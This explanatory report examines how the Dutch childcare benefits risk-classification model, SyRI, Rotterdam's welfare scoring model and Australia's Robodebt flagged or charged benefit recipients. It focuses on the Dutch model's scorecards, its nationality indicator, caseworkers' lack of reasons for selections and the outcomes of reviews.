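# Welfare fraud flags that officials could not explain: the Dutch childcare benefits model, SyRI, Rotterdam and Robodebt

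## What a fraud flag is, and the four systems in brief

A fraud flag is a signal from an automated system that someone should check a particular person or application. Many welfare agencies let a computer choose which files officials should open because they pay more people than their staff could check individually. Between 2013 and 2021, public bodies in the Netherlands and Australia acted on such flags, or on debts that a computer had calculated, and the officials involved often did not know what the results were based on. People lost benefits or received demands for money they did not owe. Courts, regulators and public inquiries later found that several of these practices broke the law.

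Three of the systems were Dutch. Toeslagen, the national benefits agency and then part of the tax authority, used a "risk-classification model" to pick childcare and rent benefit applications for review. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), was a legal instrument that government bodies used to search their combined records for benefit and tax fraud. The city of Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients with a machine learning model, a program that derives its rules from past cases. Australia's system, which the public came to call Robodebt, calculated debts from tax records and pursued current and former benefit recipients for them.

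### Why agencies select, and how error differs from fraud

Dutch childcare benefit shows why an agency would want such a system. The state reimburses part of the cost of formal childcare, from a third for the richest families to 96 percent for the poorest. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen: De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), its investigation of how the benefits agency, Toeslagen, used applicants' nationality. Parents apply based on very recent or future circumstances, and the agency pays an advance within eight weeks, before it can check much. It later reclaims any excess, so a parent who underestimates the year's income in January can owe a large sum after December. The director of Toeslagen told the regulator that the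 model served to catch mistakes while the agency was still paying advances, so that parents would not face large repayments afterwards.

There was also a political motive. From 2011 onwards Toeslagen focused increasingly on fraud, and a notorious case hardened attitudes towards it. A criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

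Fraud of that kind differs from error in being deliberate. An application is incorrect if the facts in it are wrong, whatever the reason. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes fraudulent applicants as people who give false or incomplete information in order to collect a benefit they have no right to. Toeslagen had no powers of criminal investigation and could pass suspected fraud to the FIOD, the tax authority's criminal investigation service. Its model estimated only the risk that an application was incorrect. The chance that a flagged applicant has committed fraud is the chance that the flagged application is incorrect, multiplied by the chance that an incorrect flagged application is deliberately wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all flagged applications are incorrect and that one in twenty of those is deliberately wrong. Then 2.5 percent of flagged applicants have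 committed fraud, even though the model has done well at finding incorrect applications.

Officials did not always distinguish error from fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) points out that the Dutch tax authority avoided the phrase "fraud monitoring" and spoke of inaccuracy and supervision, yet its own policy documents from 2016 described supervision as a way to find both errors and abuse early. The caseworker who reviewed a selected file could label a parent a fraudster however small the mistake. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the agency to reclaim everything it had paid. In Australia, the public inquiry into Robodebt heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, though ministers had given the opposite impression, according to a summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. If fraud is that rare, most discrepancies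 in the records must have other causes.

### The chain from data to appeal

Several steps separate a citizen's data from a final ruling on a benefit: a score, a ranking, a selection list, a manual review, a decision and a letter. At Toeslagen, the process started with the information in the parent's application and personal data from the population register. A computer system calculated the benefit and drafted a decision. Once a month it converted the waiting drafts into formal decisions and queued the advances for payment.

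Before the conversion, the risk-classification model gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1, based on how closely it resembled earlier incorrect applications. The score drew on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The model then ranked the applications, and caseworkers received the 100 with the highest scores as a selection list. The draft decisions on these applications stayed on hold, and often the payments did too.

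People handled the remaining steps. A caseworker could check the entries against other records without contacting the applicant, or could telephone, write to ask for proof, or invite the applicant to an office. If everything was in order, the agency released the payment and any arrears. Otherwise the caseworker changed the amount or refused it, and the parent learned of the decision by letter. A parent who disagreed could file an objection with the agency and then go to court. Australian recipients could ask for an internal review and then turn to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which re-examined government decisions.

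Much of the information behind a fraud flag is lost early in the process. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes how Rotterdam's model turned hundreds of personal details about each recipient, including address, mental health history and hobbies, into a single number. Ranking keeps only the order of those numbers, and a list of the top 100 keeps only the names, unless someone has arranged to include more about why those people were selected. An appeal comes last, when a judge examines the decision and has little occasion to ask why the caseworker received the file.

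### Grounds for selection and grounds for decision

The grounds for selection are the reasons the system picked a case. The grounds for decision are the facts and rules an official relies on to cut, stop or reclaim a benefit. Either can be missing, but the consequences differ.

A parent's application might score high partly because the childcare centre is far from home. Dutch law requires the parent to reside legally in the country, work or study, and use a registered centre, but it sets no condition on distance. A caseworker who doesn't know about the distance indicator can still ask for the contract and invoices, look up the centre's registration, and reach a correct decision with proper reasons. Toeslagen described its own procedure in roughly this way, with caseworkers assessing whether the applicant had a right to the benefit without being able to see why the model had selected the application.

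Perhaps an official does not need to know why a person was flagged if the official can check entitlement thoroughly without that information. Tax inspectors sometimes choose returns to audit at random, and few people think a random audit is unfair just because the inspector has no particular reason to suspect the taxpayer.

The check itself may be the same as one prompted by a lottery, but the official begins it in a different frame of mind. Unlike being drawn in a lottery, a place at the top of a risk ranking implies that something is probably wrong, and a caseworker who isn't given the reason cannot tell what. The caseworker therefore cannot focus the inquiry and may ask for every document there is. It is also unclear when to stop, because there is no particular doubt for the evidence to settle. Faults in the system are also harder to notice. One of Toeslagen's indicators recorded whether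 the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later judged its use unlawful and discriminatory. Caseworkers who had seen citizenship among the reasons for a selection could at least have objected.

The problem is worse when the grounds for the decision are also missing. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was false, or which proof was missing, often got no answer. Under Robodebt, a mismatch in the records was both the reason for picking a person and the basis of the debt. The department treated income data from the tax office as its primary source and could raise a debt on that data even though neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it, according to extracts from the inquiry's report on the website of Self-Employed Australia. A compliance officer (the Australian counterpart of the caseworker) who could not explain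 the figure had no separate finding to justify the debt.

### Where the reasons go missing

Researchers call a system opaque when people cannot trace its results to their causes. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), a paper on systems that classify and rank, such as credit scoring and card fraud detection, distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or state may deliberately keep the workings secret. The people concerned may lack the technical skill to understand them. Or the model may be so complex, and work at such a scale, that even a specialist with full access struggles to follow how it reached a given result.

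Each form calls for a different remedy, since training will not help officials who are legally barred from seeing the model, and disclosure does little for those who cannot read code. Secrecy was the main problem with SyRI. The Hague District Court found its legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). Complexity was a bigger problem in Rotterdam, though the forms can occur together. The city voluntarily gave Lighthouse Reports some of its code and technical documents but withheld the training data (the past cases from which the model had derived its rules), and the journalists could at first carry out only a partial audit.

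The welfare cases require adding a fourth form of opacity to Burrell's scheme, in which the reasons exist inside the organisation but nobody passes them on. Toeslagen's trained model produced a scorecard, a table that assigned points to each value of each indicator. The points added up to the risk score. Anyone with the scorecard and the application could have worked out which entries had raised the score, and the agency gave the regulator eight scorecards dating from 2016 to 2019. The caseworkers did not see them. Amnesty International calls the model a black box, meaning that its users cannot see its inputs or workings. That is accurate for the caseworkers but misleading about the agency, which could have shown them the main indicators beside each selected file without simplifying the model.

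### The four systems compared

| System | Country | Years | What the system did | What the official saw | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-classification model | Netherlands | 2013–2019 | Ranked childcare and rent benefit applications by the risk that they were incorrect | The selected application, without the indicators behind its score | Toeslagen stopped using it; in 2020 the regulator found the use of nationality unlawful |
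| SyRI | Netherlands | 2014–2020 | Linked the records of several public bodies and compared them with a secret risk model | A report that a person merited investigation | A court struck down its legislation in February 2020 |
| Rotterdam's model | Netherlands | 2018–2021 | Gave every welfare recipient a fraud risk score | The names of high scorers to investigate | The city suspended it in 2021 |
| Robodebt | Australia | 2015–2019 | Matched tax data with benefit records and calculated debts from averaged income | A mismatch in income and a debt figure | The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, then cancelled such debts |

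Unlike the three Dutch systems, Robodebt used data matching and simple arithmetic rather than a risk model, and it did not estimate anyone's likelihood of fraud. Its central operation, income averaging, spread the income on a person's tax record evenly over all the fortnights of the year, or of the stated period of employment, regardless of what the person had earned in each. The department then treated that average as the person's income in every fortnight on benefits. Robodebt belongs in this report because staff at Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, acted on outputs they could not explain. It is also a useful comparison because it shows that officials can be unable to defend even a simple calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, concluded that averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the income rules of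 the Social Security Act.

Robodebt ran under several names, including Online Compliance Intervention, according to its operator, Services Australia. Its end is hard to date precisely. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the end in 2020. An Australian Senate inquiry, in *Accountability and justice* (2022), estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) has since published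 an investigation of six people referred to it over the scheme.

The number of people harmed by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is not the same as the number the model selected. The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021, and by the middle of that year some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Amnesty International does not attribute all of that harm to the model. Some families came under suspicion through a tax authority team that investigated childcare providers for organised fraud. According to the tax authority, this team did not use risk scores to choose its cases, but occasionally looked them up to see whether a tip it had already received involved many high-scoring applications.

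## How the Dutch childcare benefits model scored applications

Toeslagen ran its risk-classification model every month from April 2013 until November 2019, with one version for childcare benefit and another for rent benefit. Most public knowledge of the design comes from the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November 2021 from A.C. van Huffelen, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits. The day after Amnesty International's report came out, a member of parliament had demanded the model's publication.

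### From indicators to weights

According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (8 December 2021), data analysts and enforcement staff proposed the indicators based on their experience of where applications went wrong. For childcare benefit, the indicators described the care (type of provider, distance from home) and the applicant (income, outstanding benefit debts, age, partner, number of children). The analysts then supplied thousands of applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect, and the software tested which indicators separated the two groups. Indicators without predictive value were never used.

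For the rest, the software calculated thresholds and weights. If mistakes were more common among families who lived more than 10 kilometres from the childcare centre, for example, 10 kilometres became the threshold for that indicator. The weight depended on how well the indicator separated incorrect from correct applications in the examples. A value common among incorrect applications and rare among correct ones raised the risk score a lot, while a value typical of correct applications lowered it. The parent's own contribution to the childcare bill was often a strong indicator, because caseworkers had found more mistakes where that contribution was small.

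The model relied on correlations between indicators and mistakes, and Toeslagen did not establish beforehand what explained them. A long distance may mean that the parent has moved house without reporting it, or only that the parent works far from home. The indicators also affected one another. The Ministerie van Financiën gave the example of two people registered at one address. They may be a single parent and a child, which is ordinary for childcare benefit, or two adults with no child living there, which is odd. The model therefore linked the number of people at the address to the number of children.

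The Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, a privacy impact assessment that Toeslagen's managers adopted sixteen months after the model's last run, treats the model as a regression model. Such a model, one of the simpler ways to predict an outcome, adds up weighted contributions from its inputs. Toeslagen's model needed frequent retraining on recent cases, and the agency conceded in the assessment that this did not always happen. Retraining changed the thresholds and weights, so the same application could receive a different score a few months later.

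### The monthly run and the cut-off

For each monthly run, Toeslagen loaded the income, family situation and childcare costs used in the pending draft decisions, along with other data such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address. The model gave each application a risk score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2.

The number of applications on the selection list depended on how many the staff could review, because families waited for their money while a review was open. An invented month with 10,000 applications and an average score close to the real one illustrates the effect.

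| Risk score | Applications |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 40 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 500 |
| Below 0.2 | 9,400 |

If staff can review 100 files, the selection list ends at a score of 0.6. If they can review 600, it ends at 0.2, and if they can review only 40, it ends at 0.8. A parent who scores 0.7 may therefore face a review one month and receive the money without questions in another, although the application has not changed. The parent also drops off the list if staff can again review 100 files the following month but a hundred other applicants score above 0.7.

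Toeslagen gave the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens a slightly different account. In principle, it said, caseworkers reviewed every application that scored above 0.8, and the agency filled the remaining places with the highest scores below that. But the ministry wrote in November 2021 that when capacity was short, caseworkers received only the applications with the very highest risk. The volumes also suggest that the list varied in length. An employee told the regulator that caseworkers received the top 100 applications. The *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the ministry sent to parliament in April 2022, counts about 26,000 childcare reviews between 2014 and 2019, or roughly 370 a month.

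A high score did not always lead to a review. Toeslagen left out applications that had not changed, those it had checked recently, and those already the subject of an objection. Caseworkers could tell only that an application on the list had scored higher than the ones nobody had time to review.

### Which way the nationality points ran

Toeslagen included an indicator for Dutch citizenship partly because it built the model at the time of the Bulgarian benefit fraud, and partly because its staff had the impression that applicants without Dutch nationality found the forms harder and made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After hearing the agency's explanation, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could have discriminatory effects.

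The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens printed the relevant lines from the scorecard of May 2018:

| Value of the nationality indicator | Points |
|---|---|
| 1, missing or unknown | 8 |
| 0 | −1 |

An annex to the impact assessment defines 1 as Dutch and 0 as not Dutch, so Dutch applicants received the 8 points and foreign applicants lost one. The director of Toeslagen told the regulator that being a foreign national raised the risk of an incorrect application, and the ministry later confirmed this. These statements agree with the scorecard only if more points meant less risk; otherwise, the model would have treated Dutch citizenship as a warning sign. This direction is an inference, but lenders commonly build their scorecards the same way, with high totals for safe customers. If it is right, the total had to be converted before it could serve as a risk score, with high totals ending up near 0.

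The effect of the nine-point gap depends on the scale, which the extract does not include. If each 20-point drop doubled the odds of a mistake, as on some credit scorecards, a nine-point drop would multiply the odds by 2 to the power 9/20, or about 1.37. An application with a 5 percent risk from a Dutch applicant would then have a 6.7 percent risk from a foreigner, and a 50 percent risk would become 58 percent.

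On these assumed figures, nationality alone could not put anyone on the selection list. The director made the same point, and the ministry added in 2022 that a selected person who differed on one characteristic would probably still have been in the highest risk group. That may be true of most people on the list, but for those just above the cut-off, a few points decided whether they had to wait for a payment.

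The nationality indicator did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. The model had no indicator for lawful residence, which is what the law requires of foreign applicants. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considered the nationality indicator unlawful because a less intrusive selection method was available, and discriminatory because the distinction was out of proportion to its aim.

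In November 2021, the regulator imposed a fine totalling €2.75 million for three violations, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 7 December 2021. The violations were the nationality indicator, keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and using nationality in the search for organised fraud. The regulator set a higher fine for the two violations it considered discriminatory, and the ministry did not contest the decision.

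The model also used an indicator that had by then escaped attention, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which Dutch public bodies use to identify people. According to the impact assessment, its purpose was to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. In its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), dated 21 April, the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that this indicator could be linked to nationality and said that it had informed the regulator the day before. Half of the parents selected for review had a number no more than two years old, while the median age of the number among all childcare benefit recipients was 28 years.

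Toeslagen removed the nationality indicator from the childcare version in October 2018, but the impact assessment still listed the age of the service number among the active childcare indicators. Searching the later scorecards for the word "nationality" would not have revealed this indicator.

### Reviewed files as new examples

After a caseworker reviewed a selected application, Toeslagen added the outcome to the examples it used to train the next version of the model. Much of the training data for later versions therefore came from applications the model itself had selected.

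In the impact assessment, Toeslagen listed selection bias as a risk because it examined only applications with high scores and had no capacity to look for errors among those with low scores. According to the ministry's November letter, though, staff also assessed randomly chosen applications over the years. But Toeslagen planned in 2021 to address the problem with a random sample that included low scores, which suggests that the earlier samples had been too few or too irregular.

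Selecting one group more often does not necessarily make a model harsher towards that group. If caseworkers review many applications from foreign parents and find them in order, the model gains examples of correct applications that weaken the link between nationality and error. The Ministerie van Financiën said this was why the nationality indicator lost influence and eventually disappeared. Another possible explanation is that the age of the service number, which carried some of the same information, made the nationality indicator redundant. The December letter said that a new indicator could have this effect on an older one. The weight of nationality might then have fallen while foreign applicants remained just as likely to be on the list.

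A bigger weakness was what counted as incorrect. Until October 2019, a small unpaid part of the parent's contribution could make the whole application count as unjustified, as could a missing signature. Toeslagen also wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents, or when it failed to properly record the documents they sent. The model was trained on review outcomes, presumably including decisions like these. If so, it was partly predicting which parents would fare badly in a strict and sometimes careless review, and a higher hit rate would not have proved that it had become better at finding real mistakes.

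Some of the model's examples also came from people whom officials already suspected of fraud, although the model was meant to estimate the risk of error. For the first version, in 2013, Toeslagen used checked and corrected cases from the forerunner of the tax authority's register of fraud signals. It later added the outcomes for people on its fraud team's watch list, whose every application or change went to a caseworker.

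### Who ended up on the lists

The April 2022 analysis covers about 79,000 people whose applications caseworkers reviewed after the model selected them. Caseworkers reviewed some people more than once, for a total of about 92,000 reviews, of which 66,000 concerned rent benefit. The ministry compared the people selected with everyone who received the benefit, using one model run from the middle of each year from 2015 to 2019. For childcare benefit, the two groups' averages differed widely on most characteristics.

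| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

The typical selected parent was single, poor and needed many hours of childcare. An earlier count, from 2019, of the 1,000 highest scores in a single month gave a similar result. Of these applicants, 87 percent were single, compared with 14 percent of the others, and 82 percent had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7 percent. About 31 percent lived in the four largest cities, compared with 12.5 percent of the others. The model had no indicator for place of residence, but income, household and hours of childcare were enough to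 produce this geographical pattern.

Of the rent benefit applicants selected, 31 percent did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 7 percent of all recipients. Many of the rent indicators were more technical. One recorded whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably because a round figure suggests the applicant estimated the rent instead of copying it from the contract. The rent was divisible by ten for 42 percent of the selected group and 6 percent of all recipients.

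The ministry attributes part of the pattern to demography, because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. That is a sensible reason to check such applications early, but it explains the scores less well, since Toeslagen trained the model to predict whether an application was incorrect, not how much money was at stake. The figures don't show whether poor single parents really made more mistakes. To find out, one would need to know how many of the reviewed applications were wrong, by a fair standard, and how many mistakes a random sample of the other applications contained. The ministry reported neither in this analysis.

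### Gaps in the records

Nobody can now fully reconstruct the model's early years. Toeslagen did not document the training it carried out before March 2016. The tax authority stated that it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could confirm this only from March 2016 onwards and limited its finding to that period. The ministry could use no data from 2013 for the 2022 analysis. For 2014, it found the review orders but could not retrieve the indicator scores from the archive, so a parent selected that year is unlikely to learn why.

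In her letter of November 2021, the state secretary also told parliament that she could not share the model itself because it was software and could not easily be turned into readable documents. She instead sent more than seventy accompanying documents, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources. She did not guarantee that the set was complete, because staff had not stored most of the documents in a central archive.

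Her explanation holds for the software as a whole. The process was a series of scripts that combined data from many sources. A manual such as *HT_MODEL* (2015), for the rent benefit version, describes the script that the selection team ran on the day and the files it produced. But the scorecards that the regulator had already obtained were readable and contained the part that mattered most to a person asking about a selection.

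### How far the model was a black box

Amnesty International described the model as a black box, and the Dutch Ministry of Finance gave that description some support in December 2021. It wrote that it could not say how much any single indicator had affected the risk score over the years. The weights kept changing, and if analysts had removed one indicator, the others would have taken over part of its role.

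This makes some questions hard to answer, such as how many more foreign parents Toeslagen reviewed because the model used nationality. A caseworker reviewing an application has a simpler question, which is what entries put it on that month's list. The scorecard was fixed within each run, so an analyst could have answered that from the points it assigned.

The analysts did study these points. The impact assessment includes part of a quality control checklist that required them to check that the chosen indicators and their points were plausible, and that they could explain any differences between a new version and the previous one.

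Toeslagen recorded in the assessment that the model's logic could be complex and that it could not always explain the score for an individual indicator. It rated the likelihood of this becoming a problem at 2 out of 5. A scorecard can show which entry made an application look risky, but not why that entry is associated with mistakes. When two indicators measure nearly the same thing, as nationality and the age of the service number did for many immigrants, the division of points between them can be somewhat arbitrary.

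Far more information was lost when the analysts passed on their results. According to the impact assessment, the output files contained only citizen service numbers. This protected applicants' privacy if a file went astray, but it also meant that the files didn't include the reasons for selection. Toeslagen defended limits on what applicants could learn about the model by arguing that disclosure would make effective supervision impossible. Even if that argument justified withholding the information from applicants, it does not explain why the agency also withheld it from its own caseworkers, who had a duty of confidentiality.

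The people accountable for the model did not reliably receive information about it either. In July 2017 the tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for extra checks. The scorecards had listed nationality since at least March 2016. The director of Toeslagen did not acknowledge until April 2019 that the authority's statements had been incorrect or incomplete.

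In 2020 Toeslagen began work on a successor to the model. The new design selects an application if it meets at least one fixed indicator, such as a rent that the applicant has changed three times in quick succession. It uses no variable weights or training examples. In 2021 the agency tested it on 500 rent benefit applications, under a procedure in which the caseworker knows why an application was selected and tells the applicant.

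## What caseworkers received from the selection list and what they did with it

The caseworkers who worked through the old model's selection lists did not know why they had been given an application, unlike their colleagues in the 2021 test. The tax authority told the regulator this in a written statement reproduced in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In its letter of 26 November 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën added that the caseworkers did not know the risk score either.

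Both statements came from the organisation under scrutiny, which stood to benefit from them, since an official who had seen neither the score nor the nationality indicator could hardly have held either against a parent. But other evidence supports the statements. The model's output files contained only citizen service numbers. In 2024 staff reread 1,200 files from the model's lists for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a report by Dienst Toeslagen (the agency's present name), and found no reference to nationality in any of them.

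The agency did label the selected applications "high risk", but caseworkers were not told why. Elsewhere in the agency, a screening team added the score itself to its own assessments, according to a letter in the papers of the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2023). Parliament learned of this wider use in April 2022. It contradicted what the ministry had written four months earlier, as was conceded in answers to members' questions in the papers of the Tweede Kamer.

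### How many files there were

An employee told the regulator that each list contained 100 applications. At that length, the 71 monthly runs from January 2014 to November 2019 would have produced 7,100 childcare reviews. Dienst Toeslagen later counted 26,054 in its *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which it sent to parliament in January 2024.

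The two figures can both be right if they describe different periods. The employee apparently spoke to the regulator during its first visit to the agency in April 2019. Staff were scarce then. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote in a January 2024 letter that from March 2019 the supervision teams could no longer handle all the files they received from another selection method. Toeslagen adjusted the list's length to the available staff, so the employee may well have described an unusually short list. The agency's count has no monthly breakdown to confirm this. In November 2019 Toeslagen stopped running the model because it needed the caseworkers for a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

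### One file, from held payment to decision

In an invented case, a single mother of two takes a job with longer hours, needs more childcare and reports the change to Toeslagen. Because her income is low, her own contribution to the bill is small. This and the many hours of care move her application high enough in the ranking to put it on the selection list.

She already receives the benefit, so Toeslagen keeps paying the old amount and holds back the increase. A first-time applicant would get nothing until the review ended, which took one month and sometimes several. The ministry acknowledged that this delay could put applicants in financial difficulty. If she calls to ask what is wrong, the caseworker can tell her only that her application is under review. The caseworker also cannot tell quick cases from slow ones. Checking who lives at an address might need only a look at the population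 register, while checking working hours needs papers from an employer.

The caseworker then has to check the file against every legal requirement, from the mother's work to the centre's registration, because the caseworker doesn't know why it was selected. A caseworker who knew that the hours had raised her score could have started by asking whether she had changed jobs. The other entry that raised her score, the small contribution, follows from her low income, so it gives an official nothing obvious to ask about. An official who knew that this was the main reason for the selection might have concluded sooner that there was nothing to find.

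According to the ministry, caseworkers asked for documents when they found something inaccurate. They sent a letter requesting them in 18,306 of the 26,054 childcare reviews, or 70 percent. When agency caseworkers reread 448 of these letters for the 2024 study, they judged that 441 stated plainly which information was needed. This weakens the explanation that many replies were poor because parents could not understand the request, although parents might have disagreed with the caseworkers' judgment.

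Caseworkers could not say in their letters what doubt had prompted the selection, because they did not know. A mother who had started working longer hours could go through the list of requested documents, but she had no reason to enclose her new employment contract if the letter did not ask for it. If she left out one of twelve requested documents, her reply counted as incomplete, even if that document had nothing to do with her hours.

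At this point the law required a reminder, and Toeslagen could stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In some procedures, however, the agency used a "stop-reminder" letter, which reminded the parent and stopped the benefit at the same time. Often it sent no reminder. Caseworkers stopped 10,181 childcare benefits after selection by the model, and in 6,699 of these cases the agency had requested documents without sending a reminder. In a reminder, the agency could have told the mother which paper was still missing and asked whether she had trouble getting it.

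If the missing paper never arrives, the caseworker cuts or stops the benefit because the claimant has not shown she is entitled to it. That reason holds whether or not the model was right to single out her hours, so nobody has to settle the original doubt. The analysts who maintain the model learn that the application was incorrect, but not that the problem was a missing document. The ministry later wrote that data specialists and caseworkers need to exchange information properly, because caseworkers' experience can reveal where a model needs improvement. Caseworkers can contribute little to such an exchange if they do not know what the model responded to.

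### What the reviews led to

From 2014 to 2019 Toeslagen selected 92,882 applications through the model.

| Result of the review | Childcare benefit (26,054 reviews) | Rent benefit (66,828 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 7% | 6% |
| Unchanged | 30% | 26% |
| Reduced | 24% | 29% |
| Stopped | 39% | 39% |

Caseworkers reduced or stopped 63 percent of the childcare benefits and 68 percent of the rent benefits they reviewed. The average childcare benefit was €9,971 a year at the time of selection, and reviews lowered it by an average of €4,488. In about 4,700 childcare reviews, the reduction exceeded €10,000.

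About two out of three warnings led to a correction, but this does not show that two out of three flagged applications were really incorrect, because a correction often meant only that proof was missing. In the sample for the 2024 study, caseworkers had sent 448 letters to childcare applicants selected by the model and received no reply or an incomplete one in 221 cases. Missing or incomplete replies were most common where the benefit stopped. Among 100 such files, 92 contained a letter, 88 of the 92 parents had not replied in full, and only 6 of those 88 had received a reminder.

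These sample figures allow a rough estimate of how many corrections did not follow a missing or incomplete reply. The study drew equal numbers of files from each type of outcome, so its totals have to be weighted to match the actual mix of outcomes. About 12 percent of the stopped childcare benefits and a little over 70 percent of the reduced ones involved no missing or incomplete reply. Applied to all 26,054 childcare reviews, these rates give around 5,600 such corrections, a little over a fifth of the reviews, compared with the 63 percent in the agency's figures.

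The true share of incorrect applications could still be well above a fifth. Some parents presumably did not reply because they knew they had no right to the money, and 1,343 childcare reviews ended with the parent stopping the benefit. Stopping the payment can be the right result, as in the ministry's example of a tenant who claims rent benefit for a home that does not qualify. But the fifth also includes corrections that Toeslagen would no longer make, because they reflected the strict law and policy of the time, and perhaps some caused by its own poor record-keeping.

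Toeslagen determined the definitive amount after the end of each year, on average 530 days after a childcare review. In 18,832 of the reviewed cases, the parent received a definitive childcare award above zero for that year, which leaves at most 7,222 without one. Caseworkers had stopped 10,181 benefits, so at least 2,959 of those belonged to parents who were entitled to some childcare money for the year. This is not a count of wrong decisions, because many of these parents may have been entitled only for the months before the stop.

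The 92,882 reviews led to only about 3,700 objections and 334 appeals in court. People may have accepted the corrections as right, or they may not have known what to argue against. In the sample, parents filed an objection or asked for a review of the decision in 30 of the 100 childcare files with a stopped benefit, and the agency gave way in 21 of those 30.

### The comparison of 2,400 files

By 2024 Dienst Toeslagen knew how often reviews after a flag had ended badly for applicants, but not whether its staff had treated flagged applicants more harshly than other people under review. It therefore compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that had reached caseworkers by other routes. In each group, half the files concerned childcare benefit and half concerned rent benefit.

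For childcare, the comparison group consisted of high awards, generally above €20,000 a year, which the agency checked because it assumed that large awards carried a large risk of error. For rent benefit, it consisted of changes to applications that an earlier caseworker had marked for manual handling. Within each group, the researchers took 100 files for each of six categories: benefits that caseworkers had stopped, reduced by a lot, reduced by less, left unchanged or raised, and those of applicants whom the government had since recognised as victims of the scandal.

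Agency caseworkers who had never handled the model's files recorded what their colleagues had done, without judging whether it was right. The research team had decided beforehand which actions would count for or against the applicant. A telephone call counted as favourable because it gave the applicant a chance to explain, while a missing reminder counted as unfavourable. The social psychologist Rick van Baaren and the statistician Peter van der Heijden, both professors, supervised the work.

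| | Childcare, model | Childcare, comparison | Rent, model | Rent, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 | 423 of 600 | 12 of 600 |
| No reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 | 186 of 423 | 7 of 12 |
| Reminder sent after that | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 | 44 of 186 | 4 of 7 |
| Telephone contact | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 | 44 of 600 | 6 of 600 |
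| Objection or request for review | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 | 35 of 600 | 85 of 600 |
| Objection or request successful | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 | 19 of 35 | 54 of 85 |

Dienst Toeslagen found no sign that caseworkers had treated the model's selections more harshly. Where the childcare groups differed, the difference often favoured the people the model had selected. Caseworkers telephoned them, or a third party such as the childcare centre, somewhat more often. They also sent reminders after 32 percent of missing or incomplete replies, against 7 percent in the comparison group. Among the files they left unchanged, they had written to 43 of 100 applicants selected by the model and 84 of 100 in the comparison group. The clearest disadvantage for the model's selections was that caseworkers more often marked them for manual handling in future.

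The rent benefit comparison provides little useful evidence. Caseworkers sent only 12 letters to the comparison group because they had recently checked those people and usually still had the information they needed. The agency later acknowledged that the group was unsuitable. It suggested that the childcare comparison might also apply to rent benefit, because caseworkers had handled the rent and childcare files selected by the model in much the same way. That similarity does not show how they would have handled a suitable group of rent applicants whom the model had not selected.

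For childcare, the main weakness is that the researchers sampled by outcome. Suppose caseworkers had stopped 39 percent of the benefits on the model's lists and only 10 percent (an invented figure) of the high awards. The researchers would still have taken 100 stopped benefits from each group, so the sample would not have shown the difference. They could compare how caseworkers decided to stop a benefit, but not how readily they did so, which for many parents was the part of the harsh treatment that mattered most.

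The childcare groups were also less separate than they appear. From March to November 2019, when Toeslagen had too few staff to check every high award, it used the risk-classification model's scores to help decide which to review. The model may therefore have helped select some of the comparison files from that year. Caseworkers did not see the score in those cases either.

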